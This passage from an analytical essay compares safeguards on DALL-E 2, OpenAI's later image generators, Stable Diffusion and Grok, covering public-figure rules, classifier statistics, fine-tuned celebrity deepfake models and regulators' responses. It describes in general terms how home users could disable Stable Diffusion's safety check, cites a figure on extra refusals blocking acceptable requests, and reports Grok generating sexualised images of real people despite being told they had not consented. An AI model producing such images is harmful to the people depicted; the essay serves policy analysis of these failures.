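The first group was a poor choice for learning about abuse. Employees and company friends made up 365 of the 400, or 91%. OpenAI had picked them for their trustworthiness, many depended on it for their jobs, and all of them could lose access. A low rate of violations was to be expected from such a group, and it can't predict how a million strangers would behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that restricted access isn't inclusive and may favour certain groups, which is part of the problem, but it judged limited access the right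 starting point.

Vox raised a different objection, that researchers already knew about many of the problems that recur in such systems, especially bias, so the need to discover unexpected ones was a weak reason to launch before solving them. Brundage himself said some researchers were also excited to release DALL-E 2 because others were catching up. OpenAI had conceded in the card that even a harmless preview could encourage other organisations to invest in the same technology, which a waitlist could not prevent.

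The objection about the testers seems the stronger one. It limits what OpenAI could conclude from the first weeks, but it doesn't weaken the case for releasing in stages, because a bad safeguard does less damage with 400 users than with a million. The beta was the first real test of how people would misuse DALL-E 2, since it had many more users and they were less carefully chosen. But when OpenAI removed the waitlist in September, its announcement gave no violation rate to compare with May's.

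### Public figures since 2025

OpenAI kept the block on public figures for DALL-E 3 in 2023. According to that model's system card, its measures included removing public figures' names from requests. OpenAI reversed the policy in March 2025, when it built a new image generator into ChatGPT. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it said it would no longer block images of adult public figures, though they can opt out. OpenAI argued that a finer rule would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses that the old one prevented.

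Politicians in 2022 didn't have to do anything to stay out of DALL-E 2's pictures, but in 2025 they had to know about the opt-out and use it. OpenAI still tries to block sexual, hateful and certain violent images, whoever appears in them.

OpenAI kept stricter rules for children. At launch, the new generator would not make photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, or edit uploaded photographs of children. To enforce the second rule, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell adults from children and set it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test it recognised 97% of the children but only 78% of the adults, so many young-looking adults presumably couldn't edit photographs of themselves.

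The same document includes a rare measurement of how an extra safeguard affects acceptable requests. On prompts from outside testers, the checks on requests and finished images gave a safe result 95.5% of the time. Letting ChatGPT refuse requests as well raised this to 97.1%, but lowered the share of acceptable requests that got through from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts resembling everyday use, the extra refusals barely changed either figure.

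OpenAI's two system cards from 2026 do not bring back the general ban on public figures. In the April card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI warned that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, "including political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people", and said its policies forbid them. The system checks the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. A test of the standard mode produced 685 forbidden images. The check on pictures caught 598 of them, and the check on prompts caught 529, including 60 that the picture check missed.

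For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI described a further check that examines an uploaded picture and the prompt together. This matters for faces because a picture and a prompt can each seem harmless alone but produce a harmful image together. For example, a holiday photograph of a colleague and an instruction to add handcuffs could make a false picture of an arrest.

Of the prompts designed to break the rules, 1.09% led to a forbidden image that reached the user, compared with 1.64% for the April model. In the category that includes compromising fakes of real people, the rate fell from 2.08% to 1.64%. OpenAI notes that none of the improvements in what users saw was statistically significant. The company also attaches a record of origin to each file and hides a watermark in the image itself, so that people can identify a fake after it has left ChatGPT. DALL-E 2's rainbow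 signature served a similar purpose, but it sat in a corner of the picture, where anyone could crop it off.

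## The contrast with Stable Diffusion's open release

On 22 August 2022, while OpenAI was still admitting people to DALL-E 2 by invitation, the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable image generator that anyone could download. The announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, linked to the model weights, the code and a model card describing the system's limits. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Open Future noted in *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) that most recent consumer hardware could run it. OpenAI had earlier published weights for its small GLIDE model, but only after filtering out pictures of people, whereas Stable Diffusion could draw people, including famous ones.

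The download came with a licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). CompVis is the research group that developed the model with Stability AI, and RAIL is short for Responsible AI License. The licence allowed commercial use but banned, among other things, using the model to break the law, generate false information or discriminate against people (Willison, 2022). Anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the licence too. Stability AI also included a safety classifier, which checked finished images and removed unwanted ones.

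Stability AI had also tried a staged release. It first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). But somebody leaked the weights a few days before the public release, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew's *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. The news site ActuIA reports that people on the forum 4chan used the leaked model to make nude images. When weights can be downloaded, one dishonest recipient can end the restriction for everybody, whereas a DALL-E 2 tester who broke the rules could misuse one account but couldn't give the model to anyone else.

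### Safeguards that users could remove

In September 2022, Hany Farid, an expert on fake images at the University of California, Berkeley, described Stable Diffusion as having "zero guardrails" in KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*. This fairly describes what a determined user faced, but Stability AI did supply safeguards, and the classifier was on by default. The same month, Hugging Face, which hosted the download, also opened a web version with a built-in filter for sexual images, which users could not turn off because it ran on Hugging Face's servers.

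Stability AI could not enforce safeguards on private copies of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI ran its filters on its own computers, but someone running Stable Diffusion at home had both the model and the classifier that checked its images. That person could loosen the classifier's settings or skip the check altogether without Stability AI finding out. The company itself advertised that users could readily adjust the settings. It described the classifier as a way to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user", which protects users who would rather not see nudity but does not protect a woman from a user who wants a nude picture of her.

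The licence had much the same weakness, because the licensor could complain about a user who broke the terms only after somebody had identified that user.

| | DALL-E 2 in 2022 | Stable Diffusion, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenAI filtered out graphic violence and sexual content | Images from the web; no comparable clean-up of sexual content until version 2 |
| Refusal of prompts | A filter on OpenAI's servers | None on private copies; a removable check on finished images |
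| Likenesses | A block on public figures, and on uploaded faces until September | Licence terms only |
| Monitoring | OpenAI reviewed flagged images | None on private copies |
| Withdrawing access or correcting a mistake | OpenAI could close an account or change a filter for everyone | Stability AI could publish a new version but couldn't recall the old one |

Filtering the training data was the only one of these safeguards Stability AI could have applied that would still have worked after people downloaded the model, at least against casual users.

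The reporter who interviewed Ramesh for VentureBeat in January 2023 called Stable Diffusion an open-source counterpart of DALL-E 2, and Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, called the original DALL-E "interesting but not accessible". Ramesh did not compare the two systems in the interview. He hoped people would use OpenAI's technology through its website, but that hope did not concern what other companies should publish.

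### Farid, Mostaque and the case for openness

Farid argues that someone who wants a fake nude or a fake picture of an arrest will use whichever system allows it, so everyone is only as protected as the least guarded system of comparable quality allows. His laboratory got Stable Diffusion running in about an hour. After that, he told KQED, OpenAI's careful safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore".

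Farid (2022) put it more strongly in December, writing in *Text-to-image AI* that Stability AI had made the choices of OpenAI and Google, which had refused to release its generator, "largely irrelevant". He added that OpenAI had lowered its guardrails on recognisable people shortly after Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI allowed users to upload faces about four weeks after that release, which is consistent with his account, but it gave other reasons for the change and kept its block on public figures. Competition may have played a part, though the dates alone can't establish it.

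Mostaque placed the responsibility on users. Farid quotes him as saying that "it's peoples' responsibility as to whether they are ethical, moral and legal" in using the technology. On a New York Times podcast, *Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022), he called Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression", provided, according to the programme's summary, that a few censorious tech giants don't control it. His worry has some basis, since OpenAI's ban on political images stopped satirists as well as propagandists. OpenAI gave satire as a reason for relaxing its rule on public figures in 2025.

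Supporters of open release also argue that outsiders can inspect an open model. In a May 2023 statement to the US Congress, Stability AI said it released models openly "to promote access for all", so that developers could adapt them (Stability AI, 2023). The company says in *Stable Safety* that researchers and authorities can "look under the hood". Farid unintentionally gave an example of why this matters. Google wouldn't give him access to its generator even for forensic analysis, which might help people recognise its fakes.

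But inspection helps the public only if somebody can act on the findings, and Stability AI couldn't repair copies that people had already downloaded. The principle that users are responsible for what they make also does little for a person in a fake picture if nobody can identify its maker. Farid told KQED that California's law on deepfakes required proof of intent to harm, which is very hard to get, and that it couldn't reach an offender in another country.

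The best reply to Farid is that a safeguard still limits how much one company's product contributes to misuse, even when a less restricted product exists. Some people will act on a cruel impulse if it takes one sentence on a website they already use, but won't install software to do it. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards people can get around may still prevent abuse by making it take more effort. They knew of no clearly successful attempt to get particularly offensive content out of DALL-E 2, but their evidence was mostly anecdotes from Reddit, so it can't rule out unreported successes.

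However, they also held OpenAI partly responsible for Stable Diffusion, because it had proved that such a system was possible and published many details of how it worked. They report that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration. Mostaque told VentureBeat that his team began "aggressively funding" the field in the summer of 2021, months before DALL-E 2 became public. These accounts are compatible, as DALL-E 2 probably hastened open models of this quality, but keeping it secret would hardly have prevented them.

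### Stable Diffusion 2 and the models that followed

Casper and colleagues report that by the autumn of 2022, Reddit had already banned several communities devoted to AI-generated pornography for breaking its rules on non-consensual intimate images.

In November Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, which made pornography and pictures of celebrities harder to produce. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, a *Fortune* newsletter, explains that the company removed sexual material from the training data, while celebrities became harder to depict because the system encoded its data in a new way. Users also could no longer ask for pictures in the style of particular artists. Mostaque told users that a model able to draw both children and pornography was a recipe for disaster, so one had to be removed. Farid wrote that Stability AI removed both in version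 2 after some users had made child abuse images, but Meyer describes a choice between them.

Some users accused Stability AI of censorship. Mostaque answered that they were free to put the missing abilities back. That was true, and anyone who disliked version 2 could also keep version 1, so the correction could achieve little. Mostaque's decision is hard to reconcile with his earlier position, because if responsibility lay only with users, the company had no reason to take anything out.

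Later research shows some of what people did with this freedom. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied altered versions of open image models on the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai they found 34,439 models their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. One depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Most of the models were small add-ons that teach an existing model one person's face, and making one can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

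The researchers then manually examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model from another company. They identified about 2,080 meant to imitate real people, 96% of them women, and found no sign that any of these people had consented. Deepfake models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions, so the problem was no longer limited to Stability AI's models.

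These figures count models and downloads, and nobody knows how many pictures people made with them. Not all the models were for pornography. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to hide their purpose because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) also documents sexualisation and disregard for consent on Civitai, and notes that the site's community features encourage people to make such customised models.

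In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 models on eight sharing sites that were advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. Three quarters were for sexual content, much of which involves no real person, and many others copied protected characters. Of the 23,947, 4,812 were built on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, and about 12% remained available after their original sites had banned them. Wang and colleagues counted only 935 models for imitating real people, but this isn't evidence of a decline since the Civitai study, because they searched for suspicious keywords and didn't collect everything under a celebrity tag.

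After a company publishes its weights, the sites where people share altered versions are among the few places that can still enforce rules. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for photorealistic pictures of children, which the site strictly prohibits, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse material.

### Grok and the limits of keeping control

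Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on his social network X. It runs on xAI's own servers, so the company could refuse requests, watch for abuse and fix mistakes, as OpenAI could with DALL-E 2.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which implies a total of about 23,000, with a sampling error of roughly a fifth either way. The group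 counted images of people in swimwear as "sexualised", so its figures include material much milder than pornography.

On 8 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. A week later, it barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. X could have acted from the start, but did so after more than a week of abuse and a global outcry.

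The episode also bears on Farid's argument, because it shows that safeguards on a large hosted product still matter even when people can download unguarded image models. Such models had been available for more than three years by January 2026. Grok, with its weak safeguards, still produced about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, because it was easy to use and was part of a network where millions of people could see the results.

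Governments could at least pursue a company, whereas they could not have set a deadline for the thousands of people running Stable Diffusion at home. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. The British regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. X pointed to its practice of removing illegal content and suspending accounts, according to The Star's *UK regulator opens probe into X over sexualised AI imagery* (2026).

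Even with a company to pursue, Ofcom was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same report cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects hadn't consented.

The European Union responded with a new ban, which took effect in the first week of December 2026. It covers AI systems sold for making non-consensual sexual images and those sold "without reasonable safety measures" against them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026). The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), she argues that existing law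 already required X to assess the risks of Grok, yet none of the company's three annual risk reports mentioned it. The European Commission's investigation of X was still open when she wrote.

The new ban is harder to apply to open models because it isn't clear what counts as a reasonable safety measure when users can remove it. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including about one in six of the women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 members had pages that showed their biography or portrait beside a link to a tool for undressing people. The audit doesn't establish which models made the images,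 so it can't be used to determine how much of this harm came from open releases rather than products that a company could have switched off.
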